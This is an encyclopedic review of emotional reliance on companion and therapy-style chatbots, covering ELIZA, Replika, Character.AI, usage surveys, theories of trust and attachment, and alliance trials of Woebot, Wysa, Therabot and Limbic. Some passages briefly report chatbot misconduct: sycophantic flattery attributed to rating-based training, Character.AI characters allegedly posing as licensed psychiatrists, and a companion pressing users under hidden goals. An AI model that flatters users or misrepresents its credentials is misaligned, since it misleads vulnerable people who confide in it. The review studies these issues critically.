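# Emotional reliance on AI companion and therapy-style chatbots

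## Companion and therapy-style chatbots and the people who confide in them

A companion chatbot is a program designed and sold for friendship, romance or company. Users type or speak to it, and it replies as a friend, a partner or a fictional character would. A therapy-style chatbot offers psychological support. Some developers have tested theirs in clinical trials, but people use others in the same way without such testing. People also bring their troubles to general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The deployer of any of these chatbots is the company that runs it, sets its instructions and decides how it earns money.

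### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published an account of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations without understanding what words meant. It searched each sentence for keywords, which a script had ranked in advance, and rearranged the sentence around the highest-ranking one to form a reply, swapping "I" and "you". It answered "You are very helpful" with "What makes you think I am very helpful?" If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to a remark the user had typed earlier. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapist because the role allowed the program to keep a conversation going without showing any knowledge of the world.

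Even so, some users treated ELIZA as a confidant. Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He later wrote that even very short use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's output, a form of anthropomorphism, became known as the ELIZA effect. It appears even in people who know how the program works.

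Weizenbaum relied on anecdotes, which others have interpreted differently. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, apparently to preserve the illusion. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought he had misjudged his secretary, who she believed needed an outlet for her feelings and used the one available. If Weizenbaum was right, users are mistaken about what they are talking to, and a plain reminder might correct them. On the other interpretation, they already know, so a reminder would change little.

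Commercial companions came half a century later. Eugenia Kuyda says she built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died in 2015. The idea grew into Replika, which her company Luka released in November 2017. The free version offers a "friend"; subscribers can have a "partner", "spouse", "sibling" or "mentor". Replika had 2 million users by January 2018, and Kuyda put the total above 30 million in August 2024, though this cumulative total does not measure how many people still talk to it.

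Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. Users create characters by writing a description, a greeting and sample conversations, then publish them for others to chat with. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30. Some characters pose as clinicians, and in May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had presented themselves as licensed psychiatrists. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from chatting with its characters. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, blaming high costs and possible liabilities from litigation.

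Most of the practice happens elsewhere, so the company's troubles are a poor guide to how common it is. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

ELIZA replied using rules that a person had written. Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that build each reply piece by piece from those predictions. Three other things shape the user's experience.

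Developers adjust the model using human ratings. People compare or score its replies, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that these ratings usually come from single, brief interactions, whereas people use the product for months. The ratings therefore measure how pleasing a reply was at the time and can't show how the user was doing a month later. Kirk and colleagues suspect that this is why current models are so sociable and so inclined to flatter. That is plausible, but their experiment compared warmer and colder versions of a chatbot and did not test this explanation.

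The deployer then writes instructions, called a system prompt, which the model processes along with whatever the user types. Users do not normally see these instructions. The same model will act as a homework tutor or a devoted girlfriend depending on the system prompt, so a deployer can change a companion's personality without retraining the model.

The last ingredient is memory. A language model does not by itself carry information from one conversation to the next, so to make it appear to remember, the deployer stores notes about the user and adds them to the instructions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a second model summarised each day's conversation, recording facts about the user, preferences, emotions and the advice already given, and weekly summaries condensed the daily ones. If such a chatbot asks on Tuesday how Monday's interview went, it does so because the text it is processing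 includes a note about the interview. The deployer therefore also has a written summary of what the user has confided.

### Trust, reliance, attachment and dependence

Writers on this subject often use these four words interchangeably. An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a bus driver whose marriage has just ended starts messaging a chatbot during his breaks.

A user trusts a chatbot if he expects sensible replies and expects no harm to come from what he tells it. He may show that trust by taking its suggestion to ring his brother, or by mentioning drinking he has kept from everyone else. Telling another party personal things about oneself is called self-disclosure. He can do all this without having a bond with the chatbot, just as people trust a satnav without having a bond with it.

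Emotional reliance begins when a person regularly turns to a chatbot for comfort, reassurance or company, for example every evening before bed. The term does not imply that the habit is good or bad. The evening chat may help the person sleep, or it may be replacing a call to their brother.

He is attached if he has formed an emotional bond with this particular chatbot, so that he seeks closeness and comfort from it and is distressed to be parted from it. A different chatbot with equally good advice would not do. If an update altered its manner, he would feel that he had lost something. (Psychologists disagree about whether bonds of this sort are attachment in the full sense that the word has between people.)

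Emotional dependence is reliance that has become hard to control, or that causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. For example, a driver might plan to stop chatting at midnight but still be typing at three, or be unable to concentrate on driving when the service goes down for an afternoon.

The four are not successive stages. A person can rely on a chatbot every night without feeling anything for it, or be fond of one and stop using it easily. Attachment and dependence overlap because both can involve separation distress, the sadness or anxiety that follows when contact ends. A pang at the end of a conversation is common in any bond, but distress that disrupts the rest of life, or repeated failure to cut down, suggests dependence.

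Researchers' labels do not always match these distinctions either. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking people each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were finished. Their measure of "reliance" combined wanting to talk to the AI between sessions with having used its information or acted on its advice. The driver's call to his brother would have counted towards reliance, though it might equally have been trust.

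### How many people use chatbots this way

Published estimates run from 4% to 72%. The surveys covered different groups, but a good part of the spread comes from what they asked.

Before their trial in spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults how often they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. A third (33%) had done so in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68%, and products designed for companionship for 5%, presumably of those who had used AI in this way at all. Two features of the survey push the 33% figure up. The question combined three purposes, so a single chat just for conversation was enough to count. And although the sample matched the census on age, gender and race, participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and were signing up for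 a month of conversations with an AI. They were probably keener on chatbots than other British adults.

The American figures from February 2026 are much lower. Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and, separately, "for companionship". Gottfried and colleagues report that 20% of users said yes to emotional support or advice and 8% to companionship. Because about half of US adults don't use chatbots, these shares fall to 10% and 4% of all adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. In every age group, at least twice as many people report using chatbots for support as for companionship. Some people may be more willing to admit to wanting advice than to wanting company.

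A survey for George Mason University, taken two months before Pew's, gave a result five times as high. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and that about 15% did so every day. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the sampling error for a group of that size is only four or five percentage points. The question was broader than Pew's, since a person who asks for a breathing exercise or a better weekly schedule is managing stress but may not have confided anything. The samples probably differed as well, because 53.6% is more than the 49% of adults who told Pew that they use chatbots for any purpose. Pew's sample was ten times as large, and its figure is the safer one to use.

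Surveys of teenagers show the same pattern. In July 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) that the practice was mainstream among 13- to 17-year-olds. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". This included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Slides by Robb, a co-author of the Common Sense report, give examples such as role-playing with characters from a favourite show and chatting about one's day. The 72% could therefore include teenagers who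 had exchanged a few messages with a fictional character only once.

Pew asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages narrower questions that autumn. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported that 12% had ever used chatbots "to get emotional support or advice" and 16% for casual conversation. Only 64% said they used chatbots, fewer than the 72% who had supposedly used a companion. Pew's figures may be somewhat low. It recruited the teenagers through their parents, 58% of whom said they would not be okay with their child seeking emotional support from a chatbot, so some teenagers may not have admitted to it.

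In November 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used AI chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, avoiding words like "companion" and "support". *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% had used them for this kind of mental health advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares this with the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. Respondents aged 18 to 21 had much higher odds of use than those aged 12 to 14, which helps to explain why the result exceeds Pew's for younger teenagers. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out that the survey did not separate chatbots built for therapy from general-purpose ones.

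RAND also describes a rise of more than 40% within a year, from 13.1%. Some of that rise may reflect changes in the survey question. The earlier survey, from February and March 2025, asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*. It did not ask about stress, which may well be the most common of the four feelings among people of school and college age. It also used the term "generative AI", which is less familiar than "chatbots". Use has very likely grown, but the two figures cannot show by how much.

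Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed the youngest respondents, 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had used it for "discussing their feelings or personal problems", or roughly a third of all children that age. A quarter of this group said they sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do. One in five of the children who use AI said that a month without it would be hard, but that answer also covers uses such as homework help and search summaries, so it doesn't measure emotional dependence.

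Most of these figures count people who have done something at least once, which is evidence of self-disclosure or a passing wish for advice. Reliance means regular use, which fewer people reported. Only 8% of British adults turned to AI weekly, and in McBain and colleagues' survey, 43% of young users, or about 8% of everyone aged 12 to 21, sought advice at least monthly. None of the surveys counted how many people are attached to or dependent on a chatbot. Much of the use is also hidden from anyone who might notice a problem, since 63% of the young people who had sought such advice had told nobody about it.

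## How trust in a chatbot forms

Getting from confiding in a chatbot once to doing so every week usually takes several small steps, which an invented exchange can illustrate.

The bus driver from the earlier example can't sleep, and at one in the morning he asks a chatbot to help him write to his depot manager about coming off the early shift. It drafts three polite sentences and asks whether he would like to give a reason. He types that his wife has left and he is sleeping badly. The chatbot replies that four o'clock starts must be brutal on so little sleep, and asks how long this has been going on. He answers that it started in March, and adds that he has been drinking to fall asleep and nobody knows. The chatbot thanks him for telling it, doesn't criticise him, and asks whether he has anyone to talk to. The following night he opens the app to look up a recipe, but it asks how the manager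 took the message and he stays for forty minutes.

The user's first request to the chatbot had nothing to do with his feelings. He then disclosed something small, received a reply that seemed understanding, disclosed something larger and came back. Researchers have studied each step, though much of their evidence comes from people who had already grown fond of a chatbot.

### The first contact

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support from a general-purpose assistant commonly begins as a by-product of some other task. They compare it to a friendship at work, where colleagues collaborate for a while before one of them mentions something personal. Their main evidence is an analysis of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. Because those posters all ended up with a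 companion, the analysis cannot show how often a practical request, such as help with an email, leads to emotional support.

People who install a companion app have usually made a more deliberate choice. Most of the Replika users interviewed for Xie and Pentina's *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (2022) had downloaded the app out of loneliness, often during pandemic lockdowns. The 18 Replika users in Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues' *My Chatbot Companion* (2021) had usually started out of curiosity, and their early conversations with the chatbot were superficial.

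At this step the chatbot's main advantage is that it is always available. In *My AI Friend*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2022) interviewed 19 people who regarded Replika as a friend. One liked having it there when she woke at night and couldn't sleep. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees worked the opposite shift to his wife and chatted to Replika at lunchtime and at night because he missed talking to her. Availability explains why people use a chatbot at such moments but not why they trust it, since a search engine is also available all night.

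People tend to use ordinary manners once a conversation with a chatbot starts. In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues showed in a long series of experiments that people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it if it was on their "team", even though they denied that a computer deserved such treatment. The theory that grew out of this work, known as computers as social actors, predicts that social cues trigger social responses automatically, whether or not the user believes the machine has a mind.

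*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that desktop computers have become too mundane to produce the effect. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) adds that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules. The theory can therefore explain why the driver says thank you, but not why he comes back to this particular chatbot.

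### Disclosure and the reply

To explain how people come to trust chatbots, researchers have borrowed social penetration theory, a 1973 account by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor of how people become close. According to the theory, relationships deepen gradually as both people disclose more about themselves, covering more topics (breadth) and more private ones (depth). Each person weighs the rewards of the next disclosure against its drawbacks and holds back when the drawbacks seem too great.

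A chatbot lowers the risks of confiding. Shi and colleagues list the risks of confiding in someone you know: embarrassment, judgement, misunderstanding and burdening the relationship. Skjuve and colleagues found that users saw Replika as accepting, understanding and non-judgemental, and that this helped their relationship with it develop. In interviews by Brandtzaeg and colleagues, a few people said they worried about annoying their human friends.

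The reward for confiding in a chatbot is a reply that seems understanding. In the invented exchange, the chatbot connected the driver's early starts with his bad sleep, which he had mentioned separately, and this looked to him like listening. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found AI responses empathic, and often more supportive than human ones. A good reply makes the next disclosure seem less risky, which turns the separate steps into a cycle.

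People can grow close to a chatbot without moving from small talk to secrets. In *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg (2023) questioned 28 people every two weeks for 12 weeks. The range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured, and self-disclosure deepened in at least four ways. Some users experienced conversations about daily activities, or even play and fantasy, as intimate.

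A larger difficulty is that the theory requires two people who disclose, and a chatbot has no life to tell anyone about. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), which draws on three Replika studies, proposes that the theory may have to drop the requirement of mutual disclosure. Users often still feel some reciprocity. Most of Brandtzaeg and colleagues' interviewees described the friendship in terms of "us" and "each other", and one said that she and her Replika "sort of look after each other". Most also said that the friendship revolved around them, which few human friends would accept for long. One explained that Replika was always interested in whatever she wanted to talk about.

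*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to get to know a chatbot called Mitsuku in seven five-minute conversations over three weeks. Participants liked it less and disclosed less as time went on, and at the end they did not regard it as a friend. Mitsuku was less advanced than Replika, which may fully explain the difference. But Croes and Antheunis also told their participants to talk to the chatbot, whereas Brandtzaeg and colleagues interviewed people who already called theirs a friend, which can show how a bond forms but not how often one fails to form.

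### The habit of returning

Shi and colleagues argue that a good experience raises people's opinion of what AI can offer and so changes where they turn next time. Their best evidence is a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations and asked at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The shifts were smaller in the open-ended group (5.4% and 9.5%), and the non-personal group hardly changed.

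Because participants were randomly assigned their topics, the topic very probably caused the difference, and daily contact with a chatbot was not enough. However, participants only stated a preference, and nobody observed whom they turned to when something went wrong.

Some users interviewed in early studies felt attached to Replika even though its memory was poor. Xie and Pentina's interviewees complained about its memory, and one of Brandtzaeg and colleagues' interviewees contrasted Replika with friends of ten or twenty years, with whom she could laugh about things they had done together. Memory may still strengthen the habit of using a chatbot, because returning users don't have to explain themselves again, as they would if they switched to another one. These early interviews offer little support for that, since Replika remembered so little.

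Attachment theory offers a different account of why people return. John Bowlby developed it to explain the bond between a child and a parent: when a child senses a threat, it seeks closeness to the caregiver, and a caregiver who responds reliably makes the child feel safe. Later researchers extended the theory to friends and romantic partners. They recognise an attachment by four markers:

- proximity maintenance, which means staying close to the other party
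- separation distress
- safe haven, which means turning to the other party for comfort
- secure base, which means drawing enough confidence from the bond to explore and try new things

Social penetration theory emphasises disclosure. Attachment theory instead predicts that a bond will form when a distressed person finds reliable comfort, and that it may weaken when the distress passes or the comfort becomes unreliable.

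Xie and Pentina found signs of all four markers in 14 interviews. Some people kept Replika open while they worked, or always talked to it before going to sleep. Some turned to it when anxious, and others said it had encouraged them to be more open with their friends. Nine of the 14 felt some connection or attachment. As the theory predicts, one man who had been attached to his Replika became indifferent and rude to it once lockdown eased. Heavy use did not guarantee a bond. Another man had taken two Replikas past level 35 in the app but felt nothing for either, because they were "merely programs".

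Xie and Pentina's 14 interviews are thin evidence for a theory. They recruited 12 of the participants through a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts and also interviewed themselves, which seems to account for the other two. They chose attachment theory after reading the transcripts, so the interviews illustrate the theory but don't test it. Their evidence of separation distress came from asking people how they would feel if they had to stop using Replika.

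In a May 2026 working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls companion chatbots "hyper attachment objects", according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. He uses the term because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. People also bond with celebrities and treasured possessions, but chatbots reply to them. He cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The product may have caused that difference, or people who wanted closeness may have chosen Replika.

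De Freitas also argues that companions attract care as well as giving it, because they behave as if users could hurt their feelings. Interviews support this. Many of Xie and Pentina's respondents felt some responsibility for Replika's emotional wellbeing and would cheer it up if it "felt" sad, though they knew it was a program. Some of Brandtzaeg and colleagues' interviewees felt responsible for Replika because it had no one else, and a few said that guilt made the friendship feel less voluntary. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius and colleagues, 2022) also describes users who felt that Replika had needs they must attend to. Users who feel this way have a reason to return even when they have no troubles of their own.

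### Watching a bond develop over a month

Hwang and colleagues tried to follow relationships as they formed, rather than rely on people's memories of how they began, as interviews do. They first surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, and the results fitted a chain of associations. Users who saw more of a mind in their companion felt more strongly that they were in its company. Those who felt this more strongly engaged with it more and disclosed more to it, and those who did so reported more attachment and dependence. Of the qualities users saw in a companion, an apparent ability to plan, remember and communicate mattered most consistently, while an apparent ability to feel mattered less.

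Everyone answered these questions in one survey, so the order of the links is uncertain. When Hwang and colleagues put disclosure and engagement before the sense of company, about half the associations lost statistical significance, which gives some support to their original order. But attachment to a companion may also lead people to see more of a mind in it.

The researchers then invited some of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with brief instructions to listen and respond, and could use its earlier conversations with each person. After the first chat, 110 participants rated it much as they rated their own companion on many measures. In week 2 the novelty seems to have worn off, and the gap between the two ratings widened on 16 of 22 measures. The gap began to close from week 3. Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship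 can develop within a month, from as few as four conversations.

That conclusion is too strong. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and those who disliked the chatbot were perhaps the most likely to leave. The attachment scores are also hard to take at face value, because after a single conversation they did not differ significantly from the scores for companions that participants had used for over a month. Hwang and colleagues describe a strong carry-over from one chatbot to the other, so the early answers probably reflect what people were used to feeling. On the measure of how irreplaceable a companion was, the new chatbot still scored much lower in week 4. Experienced users evidently take to a new chatbot quickly, but the study included no newcomers, so it cannot show how trust begins.

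### Anthropomorphism and the Guingrich and Graziano trial

In most of these accounts, users treat the chatbot as something like a person. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise more when human traits come readily to mind as an explanation, when they want to predict what something will do, and when they lack human company. Guingrich and Graziano tested the last of these ideas and asked whether anthropomorphism affects users' relationships with other people.

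Researchers recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day, and the other spent the same time playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 and sent in screenshots to prove they had done the task. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

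Three weeks of using Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, on a standard measure of social health or on how participants thought the task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group differed from the games group only in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a five-point scale, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the games group averaged 1.46. The gap was similar on day 14 but was no longer significant by day 21.

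Guingrich and Graziano also found that, within the chatbot group, participants who wanted company more on day 1 went on to anthropomorphise Replika more (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match). Loneliness on day 1, which people can feel without wanting company, did not predict seeing a mind in the chatbot (0.03). Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more also said it had affected their social lives more (0.52), generally for the better.

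The researchers combined these findings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables a third accounts for. The link from wanting company to anthropomorphism was 0.54, and the link from anthropomorphism to perceived social impact was 0.30. Their product is 0.16, out of a total association of 0.29 between wanting company and perceived social impact. Guingrich and Graziano therefore attribute about 57% of the association to anthropomorphism, though with 78 people that estimate is very imprecise.

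One paper on a randomised trial of Replika calls anthropomorphism a key mechanism and a possible cause for concern, but the trial supports a weaker claim. Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika, but how much they anthropomorphised it was not randomised, so the evidence on anthropomorphism is correlational. The trial measured "impact" by asking participants whether they thought the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships. On a separate social health scale, people who anthropomorphised the chatbot more scored no differently from those who did so less.

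The games group gives a further reason for doubt. Players who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported a larger effect on their social lives, and this association (0.31) was practically the same as for Replika. Word games are unlikely to have affected many players' friendships, so part of the association probably comes from people who rate everything highly. However, wanting company predicted anthropomorphism only in the chatbot group.

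Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 players who had continued with the games. Three weeks of paid daily contact did not usually create a habit. But the researchers had asked the chatbot group, for security, not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which may have limited the disclosure that social penetration theory says makes people close.

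### Competence, goodwill and what users get wrong

The driver may trust the chatbot's competence, expecting it to write a decent message or give sound advice about sleep. He may also trust its goodwill, expecting it to be on his side. Researchers who study automation make a similar distinction. According to Fabes and colleagues, a review by Lee and See bases trust in a machine on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone designed it).

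Users can check a chatbot's competence, at least in small matters. Someone who uses its advice to request a different shift, for example, can see whether the manager agrees. But users have to infer its goodwill. With people, they would infer it from warmth, attention and discretion, and a chatbot can display warmth and attention in every reply. The two kinds of trust may well support each other, since the working alliance between client and therapist also combines a personal bond with agreement about practical goals.

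The people Brandtzaeg and colleagues interviewed spoke mostly about Replika's goodwill. Some felt safe because it had "no bad intentions", and one man found it much harder to be sure of people's intentions. Xie and Pentina's interviewees were more guarded. Many withheld their full names and addresses because they thought the app might share them with other users or someone might use them for advertising. They could call Replika loyal and still be wary of the company behind it.

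Almost none of these people thought they were talking to a human. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy ChatGPT and Replika users, describes people who were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that chatbots had sentience or rights. The researchers call this "bounded personhood". The finding fits the theory of computers as social actors, in which people can respond socially to a machine without believing it has a mind, and favours Turkle's view of ELIZA's users over Weizenbaum's.

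Someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still misunderstand it. One man told Brandtzaeg and colleagues that his Replika "craves my attention" and would like him to spend all day talking to her. If he meant this literally, he had mistaken a designed behaviour for a wish. A subtler error is to feel safe confiding in a chatbot because it has no bad intentions. A chatbot bears no grudges and will not gossip. But while a friend's good intentions are a reason to expect them to keep a secret, whether a secret told to a chatbot stays private depends on the deployer, which holds the record.

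In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day. They knew it was a chatbot, but not that the researchers had set a goal for each conversation in advance. When Day kept pressing for more about their feelings, participants were more inclined to see intentions in it, and some felt pushed. One said that it had "a mind of its own". At the end, the researchers revealed Day's goals and strategies and the profiles it had built of its users. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others felt disenchanted.

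## The bond between users and therapy-style chatbots

Researchers now study chatbots with a measure that psychotherapists have long used for the relationship between client and therapist, called the working alliance. The American psychologist Edward Bordin divided it into three parts in 1979. The bond is the liking, trust and respect between the two people. Agreement on goals means that both want the same change, and agreement on tasks means that both expect the work they do together to bring it about. A client who likes his therapist and shares her aim of cutting down his drinking, but sees no point in writing down every drink, would have high bond and goal scores and a low task score.

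The scores come from the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short revised version has 12 statements, four for each part, and the client rates each statement from 1 to 5 by how often it is true. Averaging the ratings gives a score for each part and one overall.

Clients who report a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better. In 2018 Christoph Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome, so alliance accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in outcomes. One likely reason is that therapy involves doing unpleasant things. Someone who is afraid of motorways eventually has to drive on one, and is more likely to try if she trusts her therapist and sees why it should help. Improvement may also strengthen the alliance, since clients who are already getting better have reason to think well of their therapist.

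### What an alliance with software can mean

Researchers usually adapt the Working Alliance Inventory by replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name. This works well enough for the items on goals and tasks, because a program can help someone choose a goal and lead a suitable exercise without having any attitude towards them. The bond items are harder to adapt because some of them concern the therapist's feelings about the client. A client who agrees that her therapist likes her may be right or wrong, and the therapist can fill in a separate version of the questionnaire, whereas a user who agrees that a chatbot likes him is reporting only how the conversations feel to him.

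Whether that matters depends on how the alliance helps. If it helps by making clients willing to do the work, then feeling liked may be enough. But a good therapist also notices when a client is unconvinced and changes course, and the client's feelings can't replace that. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) notes that the alliance in human therapy depends partly on how well clinicians adapt to each patient, and leaves open whether anything comparable happens with a language model. Chatbots seem to adapt poorly. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that scored chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots did well on empathy but struggled to fit their techniques to the individual.

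### Woebot

Woebot was a smartphone app that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. It held scripted conversations of five to ten minutes a day and regularly reminded users that it was a robot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared two weeks of Woebot with an e-book among American students. Depression scores fell more in the Woebot group, and some users called the program "a friend" or a "fun little dude".

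Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, looked for this bond in a far larger group. They invited people who had registered between November 2019 and August 2020 to fill in the short inventory a few days after joining. Users gave Woebot an average of 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks. Earlier studies had reported bond scores of 4.0 in individual CBT and 3.8 in group CBT. Users agreed most with the statement "Woebot and I respect each other" (4.20) and least with the statement that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change (2.53). These scores suggest that users felt a bond with Woebot before they had benefited much from using it.

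The comparison with human therapy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only about one in five eligible users (36,070 of 177,212) answered the questions in time, and people who disliked Woebot had probably stopped opening it. Woebot asked the questions itself, so people's politeness toward computers may have raised its scores. The scores for human therapy came from other studies, in which clients had been in therapy for two to eight weeks. All five authors worked for Woebot Health, which made the app. They did not measure whether users with stronger bonds recovered better.

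A study of the rival app Wysa had similar results and weaknesses. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found a bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 users within five days of installation. The overall alliance score rose over the next three days, but only 226 people answered the second time.

In a trial reported by Campellone (2025), Woebot Health tested a version of its chatbot that used a generative AI language model to compose replies. The company closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news outlet STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements.

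### Therabot

Dartmouth College researchers built Therabot, a generative chatbot, and trained it on therapist-patient dialogues written by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Therabot with 210 American adults, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

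Therabot users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions: depression, anxiety, and concerns about body image and weight. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in body image and weight concerns. These percentages compare users with their own starting points. People on waiting lists often get somewhat better too, so Therabot itself probably reduced depression symptoms by less than 51%.

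Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions, and sent an average of 260 messages. Use sometimes rose in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Participants gave Therabot an average alliance score of 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to scores in outpatient therapy. The score is also close to the overall scores for Woebot (3.36) and Wysa (3.64), although both relied largely on scripts. The studies differed in participants and timing, but one would expect a wider gap if fluent conversation greatly strengthened the alliance.

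The researchers supervised the conversations throughout. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. The trial therefore supports using a chatbot under clinicians' supervision, which most people don't have when they confide in one at home.

### Tests against something other than waiting

Comparing Therabot users with people on a waiting list cannot show what made the users better. They received attention, a daily reminder to think about their mood and the hope that a new treatment would work, and any of these could help. Comparing them with an active control group, which gets some other form of help, is a harder test.

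*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week study of 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. One group used Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot teaches CBT and also offers open-ended emotional support. The other group had the same CBT course as a digital workbook. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression fell by about the same amount in both groups. App users who chose its guided sessions improved more on anxiety, though they may simply have been more motivated. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the similar overall improvement in the two groups more believable, since that result doesn't favour the app.

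In the Limbic trial, a chatbot engaged people for far longer than a document did, but the extra hours brought no measurable extra relief. This result matters because developers often treat engagement as a sign that a mental health product works.

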